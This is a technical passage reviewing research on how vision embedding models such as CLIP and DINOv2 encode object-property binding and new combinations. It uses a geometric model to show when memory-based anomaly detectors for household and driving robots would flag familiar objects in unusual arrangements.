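If the information is present but misaligned, a cheap correction might bring it out. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix $A$ that transforms the text embedding $t$ before the comparison with the image embedding $e$:

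$$\text{score} = e \cdot (A\,t)$$

Training included captions with swapped properties and left both encoders unchanged. On test scenes, accuracy in the swapping test rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. On real photographs, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for one set of swapped attributes and from 63% to 82% for a set of swapped relations, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification fell from 56% to 46%.

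Because $e \cdot (A\,t)$ equals $(A^{\top}e) \cdot t$, the correction can be applied to the image embedding instead, with the same result. A memory-based detector could therefore transform all its stored image embeddings and compare those. The experiments measured only how well images matched captions, so they don't show whether this would push two arrangements of the same objects further apart.

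A matrix trained on swapped properties such as colour does not help CLIP with location. CLIP's score stays at 31% on What'sUp, the test of spatial captions that Kang and colleagues used. A matrix trained on half of What'sUp reaches 54% on the other half, so the image embedding contains some information about where objects are relative to each other, but a linear correction recovers much less of it than it does for colour.

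### Present, but how large?

A probe can reach high accuracy by relying on a small but consistent difference between embeddings, so high accuracy does not mean that a change in the scene moves the embedding far. Evening sun would affect cosine similarity much more than that difference does.

Probes can be fairly accurate even on an untrained encoder. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested probes on the harder task of identifying both coloured animals in a PUG:SPARE scene. The probes succeeded on 88% of scenes with CLIP, 79% with DINOv2 and 71% with a randomly weighted CLIP encoder. Much of what a probe recovers was evidently already in the pixels, and the encoder preserved it. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the encoder's training gives to binding, although the visual search, where random weights scored at chance,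 is harder to explain in this way.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh also estimated how much of the embedding depends on binding. They began by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain a given object, such as a red lion, to get a vector $u$ for that object. Then they tested whether a scene $s$ with two objects is roughly the sum of their vectors:

$$f(s) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2}$$

On PUG:SPARE, this sum accounts for 75% of the variance among CLIP's scene embeddings, or 84% if each object has a separate vector for each position. The figures for DINOv2 are 78% and 86%. Replacing the vector for "red lion" with a vector for "red" plus a vector for "lion" makes the sum a literal bag of words. It then accounts for 30% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings without separate vectors for each position, and 71% with them. The pairing of colour and animal thus adds 45 or 13 percentage points,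 depending on how one takes the averages, while the paper puts the addition at roughly 10%.

Swapping two animals' colours leaves the bag unchanged, as in the idealised sum of Kang and colleagues, so only the variance that the bag fails to explain can reveal the swap. These scenes vary largely in the animals, their colours and their positions. A real kitchen also varies in light, viewpoint and clutter, so the share of variance that depends on binding is presumably smaller there. Even the sum of whole-object vectors is the same whether the towel is on the burner or beside it, except to the extent that the vectors vary with position. This affects any score that measures distance.

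Editing embeddings directly supports the additive picture. If one takes the embedding of a CLEVR scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, subtracts the vector for the red cube and adds the one for a green cube, the result is almost always closest to the embedding of the intended scene. But if the original objects share a colour or shape, this works only 38% of the time with CLIP and 30% with DINOv2. The vectors of similar objects apparently interfere with each other, which could matter in a room with several blue cloths.

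The images closest to household objects in these experiments are 625 generated product photographs. Each shows two patterned items, such as a striped mug and a floral vase, chosen from mugs, backpacks, umbrellas, vases and chairs. Searching with the sum of two object vectors retrieved the right photograph from all 625 in 54% of cases. When the only candidates were the right photograph, one that paired the same items and patterns differently, and two random ones, the success rate was 81%. Both results are far above chance, though retrieval on the more uniform PUG:SPARE scenes was 93%.

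These tests differ from a towel on a burner because their images show two objects side by side, usually in full view, and the property tested is a colour or a pattern. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh say they know of no real-world image collection that contains every combination in the controlled way their analysis needs. A towel on a burner also hides part of the burner, and accuracy fell when they let objects cover each other. In CLEVR scenes with three objects, the sum found the right scene 65% of the time instead of 76%.

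### What recognising new combinations requires

Recognising familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole is a different ability from noticing that the whole is unfamiliar, and the two may pull against each other. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what embeddings must look like if recognition of parts is to work for every combination. They describe each image by a list of concepts, such as whether the object is a towel or a pan and whether it is blue or black, with one linear classifier per concept. They then state three requirements:

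- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some region of the embedding space must lead the classifiers to report that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on some of the combinations must be right on all of them.
- **Stability:** retraining on a different permissible selection of combinations must leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

For yes-or-no concepts and the standard way of training such classifiers, they prove that these requirements force a particular geometry. The embedding $z_c$ of a combination $c$ must be a sum with one vector for each of its $k$ concepts, and the shifts that belong to different concepts must be at right angles:

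$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The first part means that changing a black towel to a blue one moves the embedding by exactly the same vector as changing a black pan to a blue one. The second means that this move does not affect the evidence that the object is a towel or a pan.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent drives a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two answers. For that boundary to stay the same whichever combinations are in the training set, every example must lie on the edge of the margin. Changing one concept must then move the embedding straight across from one edge to the other, whatever the other concepts are. The result covers training sets that contain just over half of all combinations (513 of 1,024 for ten concepts) and training sets that contain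 a single starting combination plus one variant for each concept (11 of 1,024).

Real encoders fit this form only partly. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, a sum of concept vectors explains roughly 40–60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between shifts is about 0.54 within a concept and about 0.1 between different concepts, where 0 means the shifts are at right angles. In an encoder with random weights, the average similarity between different concepts is 0.32. Models that fit the form better also recognise concepts more accurately in combinations their probes were not trained on.

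Uselis, Dittadi and Oh acknowledge that a list of concepts leaves out which properties belong to which objects and how the objects relate in space. Their theorem therefore helps explain why an encoder can recognise a towel wherever it lies, but it does not require the embedding to change when the towel moves from the rail to the burner.

In scenes with several objects, this regularity does not extend to which colour belongs to which shape. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on coloured objects left out of training. Probes on the predicted CLIP embeddings identified the individual colours and shapes correctly up to 97% of the time, but the pairings at most 17% of the time. For DINOv2, the figures were 100% and 10%. The vector for "red lion" apparently follows no rule that also covers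 green lions and red bears.

This results from how these encoders were trained, not from a limit on what one embedding can hold. In the same work, small models trained from scratch on symbolic scenes learned to recognise properties and their pairings, including pairings absent from their training data. They needed to be trained on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. This counts against the claim by Kang and colleagues that recognising objects and binding their properties are fundamentally incompatible.

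### Pairings absent from the encoder's training

A combination of objects can be new to the robot or new to the encoder. CLIP's training data probably includes many web images of towels near stoves, even if this family's towel has never been near the stove. Studies of CLIP on unseen pairings test combinations that are new to the encoder, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

The optimistic results come from tests of simple recognition. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) used an image generator to draw combinations of 140 adjectives with ImageNet's 1,000 object names. People removed images that did not match their descriptions. The team also discarded every pairing whose two words appeared together in any caption of four large public collections, and any image that closely matched one in those collections.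 The resulting dataset, ImageNet-AO, has about 23,000 pairings. In a test of CLIP models' ability to identify the right pairing among all 23,000, a large model trained on the public LAION collection was right 63% of the time and OpenAI's model of the same size 50%. Older models trained on much smaller collections scored 26% and 11.5%.

The variety of the training captions seems to matter as well as their number. Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues (2024), in *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP*, used an earlier version of the dataset and found that adjectives and nouns depended on each other less in LAION's captions than in those of two smaller collections. The models trained on LAION also did better on new pairings. However, each test image has one main object, so a model could pass with a bag of words, which doesn't record which property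 belongs to which object.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched two collections of everyday photographs for combinations of objects that never appeared together in a model's training data, although each object did appear. Given a caption, CLIP found the matching photograph about as often for these new combinations as for known ones. Its success rate depended on how common the individual objects were in training. CLIP therefore appears to learn objects largely independently of the other objects they usually appear with. They warn that the pattern may not extend to properties in scenes with several objects.

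Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that companions do matter. They measured how strongly two words attract each other in LAION's captions, using the pointwise mutual information

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Then they generated 200,000 images of an ImageNet object with a second object and asked CLIP to name the first. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Pasting a small picture of another object into real photographs produced a gap of 10 points.

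The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten results, and the caption could mention both objects. Qu and Xie required the right name to come first out of 1,000, so the companion object could only interfere. Qu and Xie also compared the extremes of a scale, where an effect is easiest to find.

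The effect that Qu and Xie found could happen to help a name-based detector. A hair dryer beside a kitchen sink might match its name less well than usual, which would lower the score. But the effect depends on what people write on the internet. Towels and stoves presumably appear together in many captions, so a towel on a burner probably wouldn't lower the score in this way.

The negative results come from tests with two objects, where CLIP has to get the binding right. In the experiments with the matrix $A$, every colour had appeared on every shape during training, and only the two-object scenes were new. But when Koishigarina and colleagues trained $A$ on the data from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which withhold some pairings, such as "brown cube", from training, accuracy was 1.29%. When they reshuffled the same data so that every pairing appeared in training, accuracy was 94.3%. So $A$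 learned particular pairings and hardly any general rule for binding.

Peng, Uselis and colleagues report the same tendency for nine versions of CLIP in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. On synthetic scenes, accuracy falls steadily as the share of pairings seen in training drops from all to none. They also explain why ordinary benchmarks hide this. On the set of swapped attributes mentioned above, 79.8% of the correct captions overlap with pairings in COCO, the photograph collection that many corrections use for training, but only 41.8% of the swapped captions do. A model can therefore often choose the correct caption without using the image, because "green grass" is familiar and "green sky" is not. This may explain part of the matrix's gain on that set, from 63% to 69%.

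These findings are consistent because they concern different tasks. CLIP recognises a familiar object with an unfamiliar property, and usually two familiar objects that never appeared together in training. It does badly when an image contains several objects and it has to match properties to objects in a pairing that was absent from training.

### Different photographs with similar embeddings

Probes and captions are indirect evidence about a detector that measures distances between images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) provides more direct evidence because it looks for visibly different photographs that have nearly identical CLIP embeddings. It searched ImageNet and a large web collection for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in a large CLIP model but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them "CLIP-blind pairs".

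According to *un²CLIP* (2025), the benchmark built from such pairs covers nine kinds of visual difference, with 15 pairs each. Differences in the relative position, number and state of objects correspond to novel combinations. A model passes only if it assigns the right caption to both photographs. *un²CLIP* improves the results by fine-tuning the image encoder, so better training can recover some of the lost detail. But the problem persists in other recent variants. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that a range of CLIP models, including several fine-tuned for such tasks, score 4–16% on the benchmark and 39–44% on What'sUp. The same models score 84–93% on a test of colours.

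The pairs prove that two images can have a similarity above 0.95 despite a difference that is obvious to a person, so a detector could miss such a difference. They do not show how common this is, because the search kept only the pairs that met its thresholds. They also do not isolate the effect of arrangement, since two unrelated photographs differ in many other ways. A detector could still flag an image with a similarity of 0.95 if a robot's everyday images of a kitchen all match a stored image at 0.98 or better.

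The search also cannot show that DINOv2 distinguishes every pair CLIP confuses, because it used DINOv2 as the standard and so could not find pairs that both encoders confuse. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) looked for disagreements in both directions, collecting pairs that one encoder scored above 0.8 and the other below 0.5. In these pairs, CLIP grouped images by the kind of object and by any text in them, even when their styles differed. DINO responded more to colour schemes and less to changes in orientation. A detector built on DINO might therefore react strongly to a new blue towel and only weakly to a tipped-over saucepan.

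## When does a distance score turn a new combination into an alarm?

A memory-based detector raises an alarm when the current embedding matches the nominal set worse than ordinary images do. Whether a new combination triggers the alarm depends on the encoder, the score and how much the home varies from day to day. Experiments on real images mix these three factors, but a simple geometric model can separate them.

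The model is idealised. Each familiar thing in a scene, such as a towel, a rail or a burner, counts as one concept $c$. Its vector $u_c$ has length 1 and stands at right angles to all the others. The embedding of a scene $S$ is the sum of its concept vectors, scaled to length 1:

$$e(S) = \frac{\sum_{c \in S} u_c}{\left\|\sum_{c \in S} u_c\right\|}$$

Real embeddings are roughly additive, though less tidy than this. In the model, the cosine similarity of two scenes depends only on how many concepts each contains and how many they share:

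$$\cos(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{\sqrt{|S|\,|T|}}$$

### One embedding for the whole image

If a store holds an image of a kitchen view with ten concepts, and a hair dryer from the bathroom is then placed beside the sink, the new scene has eleven concepts and shares ten with the stored image. Their cosine similarity is therefore $\sqrt{10/11}$, or about 0.953. The store may also hold hundreds of bathroom images with the hair dryer, but these match the new scene far worse because they share little else with it.

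If the hair dryer beside the sink is replaced with a parrot, which appears in no stored image, the cosine is again 0.953. The hair dryer does change the whole-image score, but only as any additional object would.

Moving the towel from the rail to the burner, with all three still in view, leaves the list of concepts unchanged. The cosine is exactly 1, so no threshold can detect the change. If the towel covers the burner completely, one concept drops out and the cosine falls to $\sqrt{9/10}$, or 0.949. That might trigger an alarm, but covering the burner with a chopping board would too.

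An added object is harder to detect in a crowded view. Adding one object to three gives a cosine of 0.866, and adding one to thirty gives 0.984. A robot that looks closely at a small part of the worktop is therefore more likely to detect an addition than one that surveys the whole kitchen.

Even a drop to 0.953 triggers an alarm only if ordinary images match better than that. Suppose ten small objects, such as mugs and pans, come and go independently, and each is in view half the time. They can form 1,024 sets, so with 200 stored images, an ordinary new image has an exact match only about 18% of the time. The closest match differs by one object in about 71% of cases and by two or more in the rest. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold must tolerate a difference of two objects, so the hair dryer and the parrot will usually trigger no alarm. Both would stand out in a kitchen that always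 contains the same ten things.

### Ordinary changes of light and viewpoint

The model so far leaves out lighting and the camera. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, edited photographs in nine ways and measured the radius $r$ of the smallest ball that encloses the embeddings of all versions of a photograph. The cosine between the two least similar versions must lie between $1-2r^2$ and $1-r^2$. For defocus blur on ImageNet photographs, the average radius was 0.108 for a large CLIP model (a cosine of 0.977–0.988) and 0.146 for a DINOv2 model of the same size (0.957–0.979). A badly focused camera can move a DINOv2 embedding nearly as far as the hair dryer does in the model.

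JPEG compression had less effect, with radii of 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2. DINOv2 was also steadier than CLIP under changes in brightness and contrast. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) found that moderate changes in brightness and contrast were among the edits that moved CLIP's embeddings least, and strong noise moved them most. Mirroring the image from left to right also had little effect, which fits the model because mirroring keeps every object and reverses their left–right order.

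Changes in viewpoint can affect the embedding much more. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, pasted the same picture of an object onto larger and larger grey canvases without changing the object's pixels. When the object filled only 1/36 of the canvas, the average cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the full-frame version fell to 0.77 in a large DINOv3 model. That drop is about five times the one the hair dryer causes, though backing away from the stove in a real room would probably change the embedding less because other things are in the frame. In a separate test with rendered objects at different camera distances, searching with a close-up found the matching wide view more reliably than searching with a wide view found the close-up. Storing wide views as the reference images may therefore be safer.

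The angle of view has a less predictable effect. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared nine encoders on renderings of 8,200 household objects, taken 5 degrees apart. Some small steps caused large jumps in the embeddings, for instance when a painting turned edge-on to the camera. Other jumps came from uncommon views, but the encoders hardly agreed on which views those were, so robots with different encoders would raise false alarms from different viewpoints. *The Bare Necessities* (2024) reports a similar problem in scanned indoor scenes, where CLIP labelled the same monitor "power strip" from one viewpoint and "paper cutter" from another. Tilting the camera slightly is probably harmless. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), similarity stayed high for rotations of up to 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2, although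 the test images were single written characters.

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a rearranged room can be distinguished from the same room seen from a different viewpoint. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views of a computer-generated room, one of them after an edit, such as two objects exchanging places. Choosing the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the others found the edited one only 16.9–21.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. For exchanged objects, the rate was 5.0–9.9%, while people got 97% right. These rates are low partly because many questions include an unedited view chosen to look misleadingly different. But a robot that drives around a room will encounter such views too, and a detector that compares whole images would rank many of them as more unusual than the exchange.

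### Matching patch by patch

Comparing patches keeps the rest of the room from diluting a new object. In the model, each patch shows one object, and its embedding is that object's vector. The detector searches all the stored patches for the best match to each new patch and raises an alarm if any new patch matches poorly. The parrot patch's embedding is at right angles to every stored embedding, so its best cosine is 0, however crowded the kitchen is.

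The hair dryer's patch perfectly matches one from the bathroom images, so it passes. The patches of the towel on the burner and of a second kettle also pass. A missing smoke alarm leaves patches of bare ceiling, which are familiar too. Patch matching is therefore better than whole-image matching at detecting unseen objects, but worse at detecting familiar ones in the wrong room.

A narrower search would change some of these results. If the robot searches only kitchen images when it is in the kitchen, the hair dryer's best cosine drops to 0. The vacuum cleaner would also cause an alarm the first time someone brought it in. Matching only patches from the same place in the image would catch the towel, but this requires a camera that never moves.

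Real patches also straddle the edges of objects. A patch that is half towel and half burner has the embedding $(u_{\text{towel}} + u_{\text{burner}})/\sqrt{2}$. If the store contains only patches that are all towel or all burner, its highest cosine similarity to any stored patch is 0.707. The detector could therefore respond when the towel touches the burner, but it would respond just as strongly the first time the towel touched a chair.

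### What the covariance can record

The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the stored embeddings, which records how often pairs of concepts appear together. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the scaling to length 1 and add independent noise with variance 0.01 to every coordinate. Let the first coordinate stand for the kitchen sink and the second for the hair dryer. A third of the stored images show only the sink, a third only the hair dryer and a third neither. The mean and covariance are then

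$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.232 & -0.111 \\ -0.111 & 0.232 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first image with both lies at (1, 1), which differs from the mean by 2/3 in each coordinate. Along this diagonal the variance is only 0.232 − 0.111, or 0.121, because the two have never appeared together. The squared distance is

$$d^2 = \frac{(2/3)^2 + (2/3)^2}{0.121} \approx 7.3$$

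An image with neither object has a squared distance of 1.8, and an image with only one has 1.9. In two dimensions, an image with the new pair clearly stands out.

A real embedding may have 768 dimensions, and the score sums contributions from all of them. If the nominal embeddings follow a normal distribution, their squared distances average 768, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 768}$, or about 39. The hair dryer adds only about 5.4 to this average. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the detector would flag about 6.5% of images with the hair dryer by the sink. An encoder with less noise would hardly help, because the pair's squared distance cannot exceed 8 even with no noise.

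The score responds much more strongly when a combination breaks a fixed rule. Suppose half of the stored images show a lit burner with a pan on it and the other half show neither a flame nor a pan. The difference between the flame and pan coordinates then varies only because of noise. An image of a flame without a pan has a squared distance of 50, compared with about 1 for the ordinary scenes. At the same threshold, the detector would flag about a third of such images even in 768 dimensions. The covariance can therefore reveal a new combination of familiar things if the old combinations were regular enough.

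Apart from noise, the parrot's coordinate is zero in every stored image, so the parrot adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the score, which is enough to detect it about four times in five. If a smoke alarm that was in every stored image disappears, that also adds 100. But if the camera turns and the smoke alarm was in only half the stored images, its absence adds about 1.

The covariance contains no information about groups of three. For example, a quarter of the stored images could contain none of a toaster, an extension lead and a bowl of water, with each of the three possible pairs making up another quarter. Every concept is then present half the time, and every pair appears together a quarter of the time, as if the three were independent. Each coordinate lies 0.5 from its mean and has a variance of 0.26, so every stored scene has a squared distance of 3 × 0.25/0.26, or 2.9. The first scene with all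 three objects has the same squared distance. This example is contrived, since none of the three ever appears alone, but it shows that the score can miss a new triple entirely when every pair is familiar.

Dropping irrelevant dimensions would make the signal easier to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with features from ImageNet classifiers and raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. However, they needed examples of the anomalies to choose the dimensions. A household robot lacks such examples, and a choice that helped with one set of anomalies could make others harder to detect.

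In robot inspection trials, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance detected all OOD cases, the best result among the scores compared. But it reports that inverting a large covariance matrix can be unstable, causing the detector to flag successful runs that merely look different.

The table collects the model's results. The Mahalanobis column counts only the coordinates involved and gives the values for ordinary scenes in brackets.

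| What is new | Whole image: best cosine | Patches: worst patch's best cosine | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-seen parrot | 0.953 | 0 | 100 (0) |
| Hair dryer from the bathroom | 0.953 | 1 | 7.3 (1.8–1.9) |
| Towel moved from rail to burner | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| Flame without its usual pan | 0.949 | 1 | 50 (1) |
| Second kettle, where there was always one | 0.965 | 1 | 100 (0) |
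| Smoke alarm missing, previously always in view | 0.949 | 1 | 100 (0) |
| Three objects together, every pair familiar | 0.949 | 1 | 2.9 (2.9) |

### Relaxing the assumptions

The towel is invisible to all three scores because the model leaves out binding. To include it, let each of the ten objects stand in one relation, such as "towel on rail", and let each relation add a vector of length $\beta$ at right angles to everything else. Moving the towel replaces one of the ten relation vectors, so the cosine with the old scene becomes

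$$\cos = \frac{10 + 9\beta^2}{10 + 10\beta^2}$$

This is 0.992 for $\beta = 0.3$ and 0.98 for $\beta = 0.5$. It falls to 0.95, roughly the effect of an extra object, only when a relation counts as much as an object. The detector can now detect the moved towel, but it is unlikely to do so in any home where chairs and pans also move.

The Mahalanobis score gains more. With $\beta = 0.3$, the new relation adds $0.3^2/0.01 = 9$ to the squared distance, and the missing old relation adds another 9 if the towel had always hung on the rail. Together, they raise the detection rate from 5% to about 12% in 768 dimensions.

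Probe experiments show that real embeddings contain something like a binding term, but not how large it is. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the vectors for separate colours and animals from CLIP's embeddings of generated scenes. New probes on what remained still identified the coloured animals 85% of the time, down from 96%, but identified the separate properties only 5% of the time, down from 94%. As in the earlier probe tests, an encoder with random weights also did well, and kept most of its accuracy on coloured animals after the subtraction.

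Unequal object sizes change the ranking of the whole-image results. Suppose an object's vector is longer when it takes up more of the image. A small unseen object with a vector of length 0.3 lowers the cosine only to 0.996, whereas a familiar clothes rack with a vector of length 2 lowers it to 0.845. The rack then causes the stronger alarm, although only the small object is unknown. Size can also make the detector appear to detect the towel's move from the rail to the burner. If the burner is nearer the camera, the towel's vector might grow from 1 to 1.5, and the cosine would drop to 0.990 even though the embedding contains nothing about the towel's position relative to the stove.

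Independent noise is the least realistic assumption, because evening light changes many embedding coordinates together. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such familiar variation, which reduces false alarms at dusk but also makes the detector less sensitive to any new combination that shifts the embedding in the same way.

The spread of 39 is also a best case, because it depends on the features being normally distributed, and Müller and Hein found that real features are not. If the overall size of the deviations from the mean varied by 5% in either direction from image to image, that alone would make the squared distance vary by about 77, and the flame without a pan would also become hard to detect.

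### Generalising to new combinations and detecting them

The model's additive structure also helps an encoder recognise familiar things in unfamiliar company. As described earlier, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that reliable recognition of yes-or-no concepts in every combination requires this structure. They also prove the converse under the same training conditions: if the embedding is additive and the shifts for different concepts are at right angles, such recognition follows. In the example with the sink and the hair dryer, with $z$ for the embedding before scaling and noise,

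$$z_{\text{both}} = z_{\text{sink}} + z_{\text{dryer}} - z_{\text{neither}}$$

Adding a hair dryer shifts the embedding by the same vector in the kitchen as in the bathroom. The new scene's embedding therefore follows from stored images of the bathroom with and without a hair dryer and of the kitchen without one. A classifier that learned to recognise hair dryers in the bathroom also works in the kitchen, but because the shift is the same in both rooms, it contains no sign that the hair dryer is in the wrong one. An encoder that handles new combinations well would thus tend to give them ordinary distance scores.

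A detector could still work with such an encoder. In the model, ten classifiers could identify the objects from the embedding, and a program could check all 45 pairs against a log of pairs that have appeared before. It would flag the hair dryer and the sink because that pair is not in the log. Better generalisation would make this check more reliable, since the classifiers have to recognise each object in new combinations. However, the check would also flag many harmless new pairs, and it would miss the moved towel because the list of objects stays the same.

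Real encoders also depart from the ideal in ways that could help. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured how additive the embeddings were only along directions that their concept classifiers used. An embedding can contain information about arrangement in other directions. Trained classifiers don't use that information, so it doesn't harm recognition, but it still adds to the distance between two scenes.

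The inference also fails for encoders that combine concepts by multiplication. In the small models that learned to recognise pairings absent from their training data, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found that products of concept vectors predicted the embeddings of new objects much better than sums alone. Suppose an encoder represented "on" in a similar way and added the entry-by-entry product of the vectors for "towel" and "burner". If all the entries are random values of +1 and −1, the towel's entries cancel when one compares two such products:

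$$(t \odot b)\cdot(t \odot r) = \sum_i t_i^2\, b_i r_i = b \cdot r \approx 0$$

The vectors for "towel on burner" and "towel on rail" would then be nearly at right angles, even though both follow the same rule, which also covers pairs absent from training. Such an encoder could recognise a new arrangement and still place it far from the old one. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found little sign of such a rule in CLIP or DINOv2.

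## What happened when robot monitors met familiar objects in wrong combinations?

The geometric model predicts that a memory-based detector will flag an object added to a view that rarely changes, but will miss a familiar object that has only moved. A few robot experiments partly test this prediction. Most use simulated driving, where a familiar object in the wrong place can make a car brake on a motorway. The driving results below all come from variants of one set of scenes.

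### A stop sign on a billboard, a traffic light on a truck

Elhafsi and colleagues built the scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, to recreate the two kinds of Tesla incident described earlier. In 16 drives, the car passes a billboard or poster that shows a stop sign. In 18, it meets a truck carrying a traffic light. In another 15, an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train is in the next lane. Twenty ordinary drives, with real stop signs and working lights, provide the normal images. All the anomalies made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection.

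Elhafsi and colleagues propose a monitor that describes each image in words and uses a language model to check whether anything in the description could confuse the car. They compared it with an early distance-based detector, which fitted several Gaussian distributions to an object-detection network's internal features from the ordinary drives. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the ordinary images, this detector caught 31% of the pictured stop signs, 47% of the traffic lights on trucks and 67% of the strange objects.

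That ranking suggests that the detector responds more to unfamiliar things than to wrong combinations, but even the 31% overstates its performance. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if the alarm went off at any moment while it was in view, but counted false alarms image by image. In the same stop-sign drives, the detector also flagged 30% of the images with no anomaly in view. A detector that went off at random on 30% of images would have done about as well. For the strange objects, the false alarm rate was 50%. Both rates are far above the intended 5%, probably because the anomalous drives passed through places that the ordinary drives had not covered.

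In the traffic-light scenes, the vehicle carrying the light was often a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's own object detector frequently failed to recognise. An alarm there may therefore be a response to the unusual truck rather than to the combination. The billboard scenes test a wrong combination more cleanly, although a stop sign printed on a poster is partly a new image.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls on a table. It was controlled by a single learned policy (a program that turns camera images into movements) that had also been trained on many other tasks with household objects. Elhafsi and colleagues added one extra object to each scene. In 250 trials the object looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, such as a honey dipper, and in another 250 it resembled them, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. Many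 of these objects had appeared in the policy's other tasks, so the scenes were new mainly because they combined those objects with the blocks.

This case belongs in the co-occurrence row of the household table, like the hair dryer beside the kitchen sink. The study did not test an embedding distance on it. The comparison detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error counted as an anomaly. The autoencoder flagged 51% of the scenes with look-alike objects and 24% of the scenes with the other objects, while the language model flagged 86% and 16%. The language model received a written description taken directly from the simulator, so it did not have to recognise the spatula in an image.

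Elhafsi and colleagues wanted the monitor to ignore the honey dipper, because it should not confuse the robot. A detector of new combinations ought to flag both objects, since both are new to the task. Their scoring therefore doesn't match what this question asks about, and the autoencoder's 24% would be a weak result whether the goal was recognizing the honey dipper as new or never flagging it.

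### A familiar route and an unfamiliar one

Sinha and colleagues ran the most informative test of CLIP, using the billboard and truck scenes from the same simulation. They embedded each whole camera image with CLIP and scored it by its five nearest neighbours in the nominal set. The detector flagged 86% of the anomalous images with a 5% false alarm rate.

In that run, the nominal set included normal images from the same routes where the anomalies later appeared. Sinha and colleagues then repeated the test with a nominal set containing only images from other routes. The detector now flagged 99% of the anomalies, but also 57% of the normal images. An anomalous image was only 1.7 times as likely as a normal one to trigger an alarm (0.99/0.57), compared with about 17 times as likely when the routes were familiar (0.86/0.05). A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the study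 does not report how many correct detections would also be lost.

Their explanation is that CLIP's embeddings mix meaning with appearance. An ordinary street that the car has never driven along looks slightly different from every stored street, and the detector treats that difference as an anomaly.

For a household robot, the first condition resembles a kitchen it has worked in for months. The second resembles its first day in a neighbour's kitchen, where more than half of its ordinary views might set off the alarm. This comparison is rough because a simulated road probably changes less from one drive to the next than a kitchen does between breakfast and dinner. A home robot might therefore have a false alarm rate above 5% even in the familiar kitchen, unless its nominal set covered the kitchen's usual disorder.

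The 86% also needs a control before it can count as evidence about combinations. When the store contains the same stretch of road without the truck, the closest stored image differs from the test image mainly by lacking the truck and its load. The geometric model predicts that any added object will lower the similarity, as with the hair dryer beside the sink. To test whether CLIP registered the traffic light being on the truck, one would put an ordinary truck in the same spot and check that the truck carrying the traffic light still scored lower. Sinha and colleagues report no such comparison. Their result is good evidence that CLIP detects an addition to a familiar view, but it doesn't show whether the wrongness of the combination affects the score.

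This study and its successor also compared their detectors with GPT-4 and related models. CLIP on familiar routes did about as well as GPT-4V reasoning step by step, which detected 89% of anomalies with a 10% false alarm rate. Those models are now old, so the comparisons are mainly of historical interest.

### Describing the scene in words

Sinha and colleagues' main proposal embeds a text description of the scene instead of the image. An object detector, OWL-ViT, lists what is in the image, and a program inserts the list into a template that also describes the robot, its task and the job of looking for anomalies. A language model turns the whole text into an embedding, and from there the method is the same as for images. This step is fast enough to run on the robot because the language model doesn't write an answer. The template includes the surrounding text because, in early trials, embedding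 just an object's name failed to capture how the object related to the robot and to other objects.

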